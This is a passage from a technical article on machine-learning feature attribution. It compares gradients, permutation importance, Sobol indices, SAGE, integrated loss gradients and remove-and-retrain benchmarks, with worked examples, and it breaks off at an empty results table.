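Vᵢ is the variance in the prediction that is due to feature i, including its interactions with other features. Engineers who study computer simulations call it the unnormalised total Sobol index, and usually divide it by the total variance. For area, V is 60² = 3,600, and doubling it gives the 7,200 found earlier by shuffling. For f = x₁x₂ with independent standard normal features, V is 1 for each feature even though the total variance is only 1, because V counts the full interaction for each feature.

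Vᵢ is also the rise in squared error if one removes the feature and trains the best possible model without it. Shuffling the feature raises the error twice as much because the model loses the information and also uses a wrong value in its prediction.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, prove that permutation importance for random forests converges to these quantities as the amount of data grows, under conditions that make the forest converge to the best predictor. They also found that popular software packages compute it in three different ways. scikit-learn's version and the original one converge to 2Vᵢ. A version in randomForestSRC converges to Vᵢ because it shuffles separately for each tree and averages the predictions before computing the error. Averaging over many shuffles amounts to predicting without the feature, which removes the extra error caused by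 using wrong values.

With independent features, the factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking. With correlated features, the versions can rank features differently, and the error added by shuffling a feature no longer tracks the error added by removing it. If f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error of the best predictor by 2. Removing x₁ and retraining raises it by only 0.19, because x₂ carries most of the same information. Bénard and colleagues split the permutation score into three parts and conclude that one of them, which grows with the dependence between features, has no clear interpretation. Their replacement ignores a feature's splits in the existing trees and recomputes the predictions from the training data, which approximates retraining with much less computation.

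The random column is again an exception. Its V is 1,600, so the formula gives a permutation importance of 3,200, but the actual value on new houses is 0. The model isn't the best predictor, and its errors depend on the random number. It overprices houses with high random numbers and underprices those with low ones.

### Small gradients imply little variance

Gradients and shuffling can now be compared directly, since for the best predictor with independent features one depends on E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] and the other on Vᵢ. A function that is nearly flat everywhere can't vary much, and a Poincaré inequality makes this precise:

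Vᵢ ≤ Kᵢ × E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

The constant Kᵢ depends only on the feature's distribution. It is 1 for a standard normal feature and σ² for a normal feature with standard deviation σ. The factor σ² cancels the gradient's dependence on the feature's units. Sobol and Kucherenko published a link of this kind between derivatives and Sobol indices in 2009. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss give a short proof in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016). They hold the other features fixed, apply the one-dimensional inequality to f as a function of xᵢ, and then average over the other features.

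For the best predictor with independent features, permutation importance is therefore at most 2Kᵢ times the mean squared gradient. If a feature's mean squared gradient is close to zero, shuffling the feature can't reduce accuracy much. Engineers use the bound to screen the inputs of slow simulations, because a simulation that also returns its gradient gives the derivatives for all inputs at once. Roustant and colleagues give the example of dropping any input whose bound is below 5% of the total variance.

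The bound runs only one way. A large mean squared gradient doesn't imply a large permutation importance, as this model shows:

f = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000x₂)

Suppose the best predictor is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), where the two features are independent and standard normal. The derivative with respect to x₁ is always 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), whose square averages about 50. By mean squared gradient, x₂ is therefore about 50 times as important as x₁. But x₂ never moves the prediction more than 0.01 away from x₁, and its permutation importance is 0.0001, compared with 2 for x₁.

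Neither ranking is a mistake. The table gives the rise in mean squared error for disturbances of increasing size.

| Disturbance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with standard deviation 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Shuffling | 2 | 0.0001 |

When the noise is very small, adding it to x₂ does 50 times as much harm as adding it to x₁. The harm is equal at a standard deviation of 0.01, and beyond that, more noise in x₂ does no further harm. The plain gradient is therefore the wrong measure if the errors of interest are larger than the ripples in the function. Averaging the gradients over noise before squaring them, as SmoothGrad does, removes the ripples. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared gradient becomes 1 for x₁ and practically 0 for x₂.

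The tightness of the bound also depends on the scale used to record a feature. Roustant and colleagues take f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features. Each feature accounts for half the variance, which is exactly what the bound gives. They then replace each feature with its percentile, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust the function to keep all predictions the same. The mean squared gradient becomes infinite, because near 0 and 1 a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a huge change in the original value.

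For some distributions no finite constant exists. Suppose a feature takes values only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, with equal probability, and a smooth model predicts 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The model's gradient is zero at every example, but if the model is the best predictor, shuffling the feature raises the squared error by 0.5. Many columns in real tables have gaps like this, including any recorded as yes or no, and a small gradient at the data points doesn't indicate how much those columns matter.

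Mathematicians are still tightening these bounds. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) gives squared derivatives different weights at different values of the feature, and *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) continues that work for a family of multivariate distributions. Tighter bounds make screening more efficient, but they are still upper bounds rather than estimates.

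### Integrating the loss gradient

The averages described so far either cancel out or leave out the labels. Hentschel's decomposition of explained fit, published in May 2026, avoids both problems by averaging loss gradients along a path instead of only at the input. Explained fit is how much lower a model's average loss is than that of a baseline prediction, such as the average price. The decomposition aims to divide this amount among the features of a trained model.

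For an example with input x and true answer y, and a baseline input x′, the score for feature i is

φᵢ(x, y) = −(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(f(x′ + α(x − x′)), y)/∂xᵢ dα

The feature's contribution is the average of φᵢ over the dataset. This method applies Integrated Gradients to the loss computed with the true label and reverses the sign, so a positive score means an improvement.

The scores add up exactly, for the same reason as in Integrated Gradients for predictions: the slopes along the path add up to the total change. For each example,

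φ₁ + … + φₚ = ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)

*Euler Decomposition of Explained Fit*, the PyPI page for the method's software package, gives the same sum. Averaging both sides over the dataset gives the explained fit, which is the baseline's average loss minus the model's. This average isn't zero for the best predictor, because the path includes points away from the input x. The model's errors cancel at x, but partway along the path the prediction is still too close to the baseline, and the loss gradient shows that moving towards x would reduce the loss.

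For a linear model with squared error, the integral has a simple solution. Write b for the baseline prediction and uᵢ for the part of the prediction due to feature i, such as 60 × area. Then

φᵢ = uᵢ × [(y − b) + (y − f(x))]

The house from the discussion of loss gradients has area 1, age 0 and random number 0.5. The baseline prediction is 300, the model predicts 380, and the house sold for 360. The bracket is 60 − 20 = 40, so area gets 60 × 40 = 2,400 and the random column gets 20 × 40 = 800. They add up to 3,200, which is the drop in squared error from 3,600 to 400.

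The random column's positive score is odd, since the prediction would have been exactly right without it. On the way from 300 to 380, though, it helped to move the prediction towards 360 before it helped to overshoot. A score for one house depends on such coincidences, and the average over many new houses is more informative:

| Column | Mean squared gradient | Rise in squared error after shuffling | Average integrated loss gradient |
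|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3,600 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Age | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Random numbers | 1,600 | 0 | −1,600 |

The contributions add up to 2,400, the model's explained fit. They have the same sizes as the mean squared gradients, because the columns are standardised and unrelated, but the random column's contribution is negative because this calculation uses the labels. Of the gradient-based averages considered here, only this one ranks the random column last.

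The labels have to come from new data. Suppose we fit the model by ordinary least squares to a small training set whose columns happen to be uncorrelated. Its training errors are then uncorrelated with every column, and the random column's contribution on the training data is +1,600. Hentschel shows that in this setting the decomposition gives the same proportions as suitably averaged SHAP values and Integrated Gradients. So effect and performance coincide on the data used to fit a least-squares model, but this is because the model has already fit the labels, including their noise.

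For a two-class model, the baseline is a constant probability and the loss is cross-entropy. If the logit is a sum of parts, as in logistic regression, each part's score is its size times the average of (y − p) along the path, where y is the true class (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of class 1. If the logit goes from 0 at the baseline to 3, p averages about 0.785. If the true class is 1, the average of (y − p) is 0.215, so a feature that contributed 2 of the 3 units gets 0.43. If the true class is 0, the same feature gets −1.57, because a confident wrong prediction raises cross-entropy more than a confident correct one lowers it.

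A neural network has no such closed form for its input features, and one must approximate the integral with many gradient evaluations per example.

### Trees, paths and baselines

Decision trees need different handling because a tree's prediction changes only when the input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Hentschel suggests treating each tree in a forest or boosted model, or a group of trees, as one component, which gives scores to trees instead of columns. To score the columns, one can follow the straight path from the baseline to the input and assign each jump in the loss to the column whose threshold the path crosses. The jumps still add up to the total change in loss.

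Suppose one tree adds 50 to the price if the area is above 90 square metres, and another adds 30 if the house is less than 25 years old. The baseline is a 40-year-old house of 80 square metres with a predicted price of 250. The actual house is 20 years old, measures 100 square metres, and sold for 330, exactly as predicted. The path crosses the area threshold halfway along and the age threshold three quarters of the way along. The squared error falls from 6,400 to 900 and then to 0, so area gets 5,500 of the reduction and age gets 900.

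If the age threshold moves from 25 to 35 years, both predictions stay the same, but the path crosses the age threshold first. Age then gets 3,900 and area gets 2,500. The ranking reverses because squared error falls fastest when the prediction is far off, so the feature whose threshold is crossed first gets more of the credit. The path affects Integrated Gradients for predictions only when features interact, but it can affect the attributions for the loss even when the model just adds up the effects of its features.

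The choice of baseline affects the total explained fit as well as how it is divided among the features. Consider a perfect model of y = x², with x standard normal. If the baseline is the average prediction, 1, the explained fit is 2. If the baseline is the prediction for the average input, x = 0, the explained fit is 3. The two baselines are the same in a linear model, but in a neural network, a path through input space has to start at a particular input, whose prediction may differ from the average prediction.

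Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. They designed this method, expected gradients, for explaining predictions and for training networks whose explanations have more desirable properties. It beat Integrated Gradients with a single baseline on 17 of 18 benchmark tests with correlated synthetic features, mostly by small margins.

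Applying expected gradients to the loss would change the total being divided among the features. Each example would start from the prediction for another random example, which is a worse guess than the average. For the best predictor under squared error, the scores would add up to twice the explained variance. If that predictor is also linear and its features are independent, each score equals the feature's permutation importance. The choice of baseline therefore affects what "performance" means, since a single average baseline measures improvement over an average guess, while many real baselines measure the harm from a wrong value.

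Correlated features bring another complication. In the earlier example, f = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, each feature gets a contribution of 1.9, although removing either one and retraining would cost only 0.19. Contributions can also be negative for useful features. If the best predictor is 3x₁ − x₂ and the correlation is 0.5, x₂ gets −0.5, yet removing it and retraining would raise the squared error by 0.75. Hentschel acknowledges that negative contributions can come from the way features combine and don't necessarily indicate a defective feature. A column with a negative contribution is therefore a candidate for a retraining test, and deleting it without one could make the model worse. (A suppressor variable can get a score of exactly zero for the same reason.)

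### How much do the rankings differ in practice?

Hentschel warns that a feature can contribute a lot to predictions while making them less accurate, particularly on new data, where a model may be overconfident. The random column is such a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't detect this when applied to predictions, because they don't use the true answers.

He ran two experiments on real data, one predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa, and the other predicting whether an adult's income was high. In both, he scored the features on examples kept out of training. For house prices, the decomposition agreed closely with SAGE, another performance-based method, but not with SHAP or permutation importance. For income, it disagreed with SAGE too, even though the model was a simple logistic regression.

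### SAGE

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, a method that divides a model's accuracy among its features without using gradients. For any subset S of the features, SAGE gives the model only those features and averages its predictions over possible values of the others. v(S) is how much lower the average loss is with these predictions than with the model's average prediction. A feature's score is the average increase in v from adding that feature, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. These scores are Shapley values, a concept from game theory, and they sum to v for the full set of features.

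SAGE handles interactions and duplicates more evenly than shuffling. For f = x₁x₂ with independent standard normal features, neither feature reduces the loss alone, but together they reduce it by 1. SAGE therefore gives each feature 0.5, while shuffling gives each 2. SAGE scores equal the average of SHAP values computed for the loss.

The scores depend heavily on how missing features are treated. Suppose the table lists the area of each house twice and the model uses only the first copy. Averaging over the values that are plausible given the known features gives both copies 1,800, because either copy determines the other. Drawing the missing values from their overall distribution instead gives 3,600 to the copy that the model uses and 0 to the other. Covert and colleagues define SAGE the first way but approximate it the second way, because plausible values are hard to generate. They note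 that the approximation reflects the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less.

For the three-column house model, SAGE gives 3,600, 400 and −1,600, the same as the integrated loss gradient. Hentschel shows that the two methods agree whenever the loss is squared error and the prediction is a sum of separate parts. He argues that his method is better grounded elsewhere, because SAGE runs the model on invented combinations of features while his evaluates only real inputs. This is true of the closed-form versions, which need only the parts of each actual prediction, but not of a neural network scored through its inputs. There the integral runs over points between the baseline and the input, such as a photograph faded halfway to grey, which is no more real than a photograph with some pixels replaced.

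Another advantage of SAGE over a straight path is that its scores, by definition, don't change if one records a feature on a different scale, such as the logarithm of a gene count, and adjusts the model to match. Integrated loss gradients can change, because a straight line between two gene counts is not straight on a logarithmic scale. However, gradients take less computation, since SAGE has to sample many subsets and fill-in values, while the closed-form decomposition takes a single pass through the data.

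Shapley values can also divide performance measures that have no useful derivative. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) does this for the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A tiny change in one feature usually leaves the order of the examples unchanged, so the gradient of the AUC is zero or undefined. Banks often judge credit models by how well they rank borrowers, which is slightly different from what the loss gradient measures.

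### Standard errors

A contribution of 400 is unreliable if another sample of houses could easily have given −400. Hentschel's contributions are averages over examples, so their standard errors are easy to compute. Each is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of examples. If age's scores average 400 with a standard deviation of 6,000 across 900 houses, the standard error is 200. Hentschel says existing methods don't provide such standard errors directly.

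The claim is fair for SAGE as published. The confidence intervals that Covert and colleagues give describe only the error from sampling a limited number of subsets. Running the algorithm longer on the same 900 houses can make the intervals as narrow as you like, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other houses.

That claim is too strong if it covers all rivals. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026), an early version of which appeared in 2022, tests whether a feature contributes to a fixed model's performance. The method replaces the feature with a typical value, such as its average in the training data, and records the change in loss for each test example. If the feature is useless, the loss should rise for no more than half of the examples, apart from chance. Counting the rises therefore gives a p-value, much as counting heads tests whether a coin is biased, and the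 same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the median change. Both are exact for any number of examples, whereas an ordinary standard error relies on a large sample. The method requires no retraining or gradients.

AICO doesn't divide the explained fit among features, because its medians don't sum to a meaningful total. A median can also miss features that matter a lot in a minority of cases. Suppose masking a feature raises the squared error by 1,000 for 40% of houses and lowers it by 10 for the rest. The error rises by 394 on average, but the median change is a fall of 10, so AICO would give no evidence that the feature helps. The average is a better summary for a lender worried about a few large losses.

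Other methods also provide intervals that account for the limited sample. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) derives confidence intervals and tests for a quantity similar to SAGE. This quantity measures how useful a feature is in the population, not in one particular model, so the random column's true score would be zero no matter how a badly trained model used it. For effects on predictions, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) provides intervals for the average size of SHAP values and reports that none existed before.

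The simple formula for the standard error also works without gradients. It applies to any score that is an average of separate values for independent examples, such as the average rise in loss when one replaces a feature with a fixed value. Hentschel's method is distinctive because it combines three properties. Its contributions describe one fixed model, add up exactly to that model's explained fit, and come with standard errors that reflect the limited number of test examples.

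## What happens when the features with the largest gradients are removed?

If a ranking of features is right, removing the top-ranked features should matter more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. An effect test measures how much the trained model's prediction changes, while a performance test measures accuracy, either for the same model or for a new one trained on the reduced data. Plain gradients often do badly on both tests, partly because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and removing a feature is usually a large change.

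### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

Samek and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (2017), remove parts of an image in rank order and record the class score after each step. The faster the score falls, the better the ranking. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, added the reverse test, which starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in rank order and records how fast the class probability rises. (The choice between logit and probability matters here too, because a function added to every logit shifts only the logits.)

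For example, take the model

f = (the smaller of 1 and a + b) + 0.2c

At the input (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 1.2 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2). Feature c has the largest gradient, although it accounts for only a sixth of the prediction.

| Order | Predictions as features are set to 0 | Predictions as features are restored from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b (by gradient) | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 |
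| a, b, c | 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 |

During deletion, where lower is better, the average prediction is 0.67 for the gradient's order and 0.47 for the other order. During insertion, where higher is better, it is 0.87 for the gradient's order and 1.07 for the other. The gradient's order does worse on both tests because of saturation.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), score the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Write φ for the attribution scores and I for a change subtracted from the input. Then

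infidelity = average over I of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first term is the change in output that the scores predict, and the bracket is the change that occurs. The analyst chooses which input changes I to average over, and that choice can determine which method has the lower infidelity. For the earlier curve 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient is 0.034 and Integrated Gradients gives 0.993. If I is 0.01, the gradient's error is practically zero and Integrated Gradients overstates the change in output by a factor of almost 30. If I is 1, which removes the feature, Integrated Gradients is exact and the gradient's infidelity is 0.92.

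### Unfamiliar inputs

A photograph with 90% of its pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may misclassify it even if the remaining pixels contain enough information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information remained.

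Hooker and colleagues also used artificial data to argue for retraining. Each example had 16 features that shared a noise term, and only four of them also carried a signal about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were a good one, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative features.

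They treat the first result as an error of the test, but a smaller version of the data suggests a different reading. Let z and n be independent standard normal numbers, let the label be whether z is positive, and let the features be

x₁ = 2z + n, x₂ = z + n, x₃ = n

each with a tiny measurement error. A least-squares model ends up using (x₁ − x₃)/2, which is almost exactly z. It relies on x₃ to cancel the noise in x₁, though x₃ alone is useless for predicting the label. (Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.) Setting x₃ to its average of 0 leaves z + n/2, which has the right sign only about 85% of the time. A new model trained without x₃ can use x₁ − x₂ instead and is almost always right.

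So the original model depends on x₃, even though a new model trained on the same data could manage without it. Some of the drop in accuracy without retraining comes from unfamiliar inputs, but some can come from losing features that the original model uses and a new model wouldn't need.

### Remove and retrain

The benchmark by Hooker and colleagues is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

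1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

They tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. They included a random ranking and an edge detector for comparison. In a supplement, they also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

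| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 | 12.4 | 55.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 | 9.2 | 55.0 |

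In the removal test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on Food 101, where removing 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy only from 84.5% to 83.1%. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than everything else: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

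The gradient did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative. The last 10% removed therefore had the most negative derivatives, and the network also responds strongly to those pixels. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 57.5% when only the top tenth of pixels by gradient was kept and 56.1% when only the bottom tenth was kept, both far above the accuracy with a random tenth. When the researchers squared the derivatives, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the gradient did slightly better than random, so "no better than random" is a fair summary only of signed gradients.

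The success of SmoothGrad-Squared is also open to question, because plain gradients beat it on all three datasets when only the top tenth of pixels was kept. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar. SmoothGrad-Squared tends to mark whole objects, and removing a whole object leaves nothing to reconstruct it from. Plain gradients tend to mark scattered pixels, which are easy to fill in from their neighbours, so removing them has little effect, but keeping them preserves a coarse version of the whole picture.

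Other work supports this explanation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing up to 70% of the pixels, chosen by Integrated Gradients, did not reduce accuracy, and methods with smooth maps did best. The researchers' own method produced more detailed maps, and it did as well as the smooth methods once they blurred those maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours so that the network needs no retraining. Rong and colleagues, who introduced ROAD in 2022, also pointed out that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class, for example when the pixels removed from a photograph of a bird form the bird's outline.

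### A different model

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it replaces the model that the attributions were meant to explain. In the earlier table that lists each house's area twice, removing the copy that the model uses and retraining does not lower accuracy, because the new model uses the other copy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they test several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset, whereas tests without retraining measure a particular model.

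Redundancy of this kind also limits how features can be ranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If the data contain two copies of the area, for example, one model may use the first copy and an equally accurate model the second. A faithful ranking must put a different copy first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two copies unranked, which makes it incomplete.

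### Top pixels against bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test one assumption: that pixels with larger absolute gradients are more relevant to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

Both accuracies come from new networks trained and tested on images with all other pixels set to zero. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful than those with the largest.

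They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on images slightly altered to mislead them. They varied k from 5% to 100% and averaged each result over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
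| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below 40% | Largely as the assumption predicts |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below 40% | Largely as the assumption predicts |

So for the two standard ResNets, a new network learned more from the pixels ranked last by gradient than from those ranked first. The signs of the gradients can't explain this, because the ranking used absolute values. On SVHN with a tenth of the pixels kept, adversarial training improved the score by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Training against larger alterations improved the scores further on all four datasets.

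Shah and colleagues repeated the test with gradients of the cross-entropy loss instead of the logit and found the same pattern. Masking pixels with random noise instead of zeros didn't change the results on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, the results were similar but less consistent across architectures, especially when few pixels remained.

DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, since it assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and they built a dataset in which the pixels that matter are known.

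### Gradients in an empty block

Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains a drawing of a square with two diagonals and has no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the null block almost never changed their predictions, so they were not relying on it. But their gradients were large in both the null block and the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks were large only in the digit.

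Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also shows where the digit appears in other images. As a control, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit but not the null block. The networks had also learned to use only the top of the image, and their accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing, on images with the digit at the bottom.

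The gradient still correctly describes the effect of small changes. A network that has to read digits in either position responds to faint digit-like strokes in both, so adding such strokes to the null block would change the logit, even though removing the drawing already there does not. Shah and colleagues accept that the gradients reflect such hypothetical changes and call this natural in hindsight. They object that a user who sees the null block highlighted will conclude that the drawing influenced the prediction. That conclusion is wrong, and the gradient does not support it, because the effect of small changes does not determine the effect of removing the drawing.

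A smaller version of the problem fits on one line. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and all the others are 0. The model

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

is always right. At the input with x₁ = 1, its gradient is 1 for each of the first five features and 0 for the rest. The gradient correctly dismisses the five features that never matter, but it can't show which of the other five mattered this time. Gradient × input can, since it multiplies four of the derivatives by zero. That repair is less dependable in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains a drawing and its pixels are not all zero.

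A neural network could in principle learn a function whose gradient singles out x₁, but Shah and colleagues prove that training needn't produce one. For their theorem, they replace each number with a block of several numbers, add a little noise, and consider networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such networks, if it converges, finds a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that its least confident correct answer is as confident as possible. They show that one such classifier has loss gradients of exactly the same length in every block where the signal could appear, and of zero in all the others. The theorem establishes only that such a solution exists for an idealised network, but a real network with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-number example, had the same pattern of gradients.

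### Why adversarial training helps

For a small alteration of length at most ε, the worst loss an attacker can cause is approximately

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖

where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ is the length of the loss gradient. Adversarial training lowers this worst loss, so it penalises the network for being sensitive to features unless the sensitivity pays for itself in accuracy.

The ten-number example shows how adversarial training affects leakage. Shah and colleagues let the attacker change each number by up to 0.35. When x₁ = 1, the attacker can subtract 0.35 from each of the five features, which lowers their sum from 1 to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 and makes the simple model predict the wrong label. A model can resist this attack by ignoring any number between −0.5 and 0.5. It would still use x₁, which is 0.65 after the attack, and ignore the other four features, which are −0.35. This model's gradient is zero for the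 four features at 0 and nonzero only for x₁. In the experiment, the gradients of adversarially trained networks also highlighted only the feature that carried the signal.

Adversarial training therefore improves the gradient by changing the model, which doesn't help a user who wants to explain an existing standard network. It also reduces accuracy, which fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026.

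The benefit of adversarial training was also smaller there. On ROAD, where higher scores are better, it raised the plain gradient's score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, left it at 0.13 on ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet), and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST. Adding the paper's blurring layer brought the scores to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.23. Integrated Gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on every dataset and network. ROAD fills in pixels and keeps the same model, while DiffROAR retrains the model, so the two sets of results are compatible. But the large gains on DiffROAR seem to depend partly on the test.

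### What complete methods can't tell

Integrated Gradients, which looks like the natural remedy when the gradient fails a removal test, can be useless for another common purpose, learning how the model behaves near the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

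The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood being studied, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

The proof relies on being able to change the model far from the input, as an example with one feature shows. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2, so it also equals 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both models, because both predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. But raising the feature slightly from the input increases A's prediction and decreases B's. The models can be distinguished by their gradients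 at the input, which are 1 and −2, but not by their scores.

In general, suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of a correct decision in the worst case of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which a coin flip also achieves. The plain gradient, in contrast, can separate models that respond to a feature from models that barely do with perfect reliability, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. Its guarantee ends there, and for larger changes it can fail as badly as in the saturation examples.

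The scores can still correctly measure contributions, as they did in Koenen and Wright's simulation. Bilodeau and colleagues instead ask what would happen if a feature changed from its current value.

The worst case over all possible models might never arise in practice, so they also looked at averages. For the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the prediction more than decreasing it, and if the prediction responds much to the feature at all. They determined the correct answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed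 close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

Their advice is to define the question precisely and then query the model. For example, to find out whether a prediction changes by more than ε when a feature moves by up to δ, one can try n random values in that range. If the prediction never changes faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting a real response is at least

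1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries give a chance of over 90%.

### Models with known rules

Removal tests and retraining are indirect ways of finding out what a network uses. In *WOMBAT* (October 2026), Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues avoid having to infer this by setting every weight by hand. They built 14 graph neural networks, which pass messages between bonded atoms, and each detects one group of atoms in a molecule, such as a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules. Setting an atom's features to zero in these networks has exactly the same effect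 as taking the atom out of the calculation, so removal is well defined.

Each network had two versions that make the same decisions. In the first, the output is the strength of the best match anywhere in the molecule. In the second, the output rises to 1 once a match is complete and stays there. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that an atom in the group outranks an atom outside it. Random ranking would give 0.5.

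| Method | Strongest match | Output levels off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
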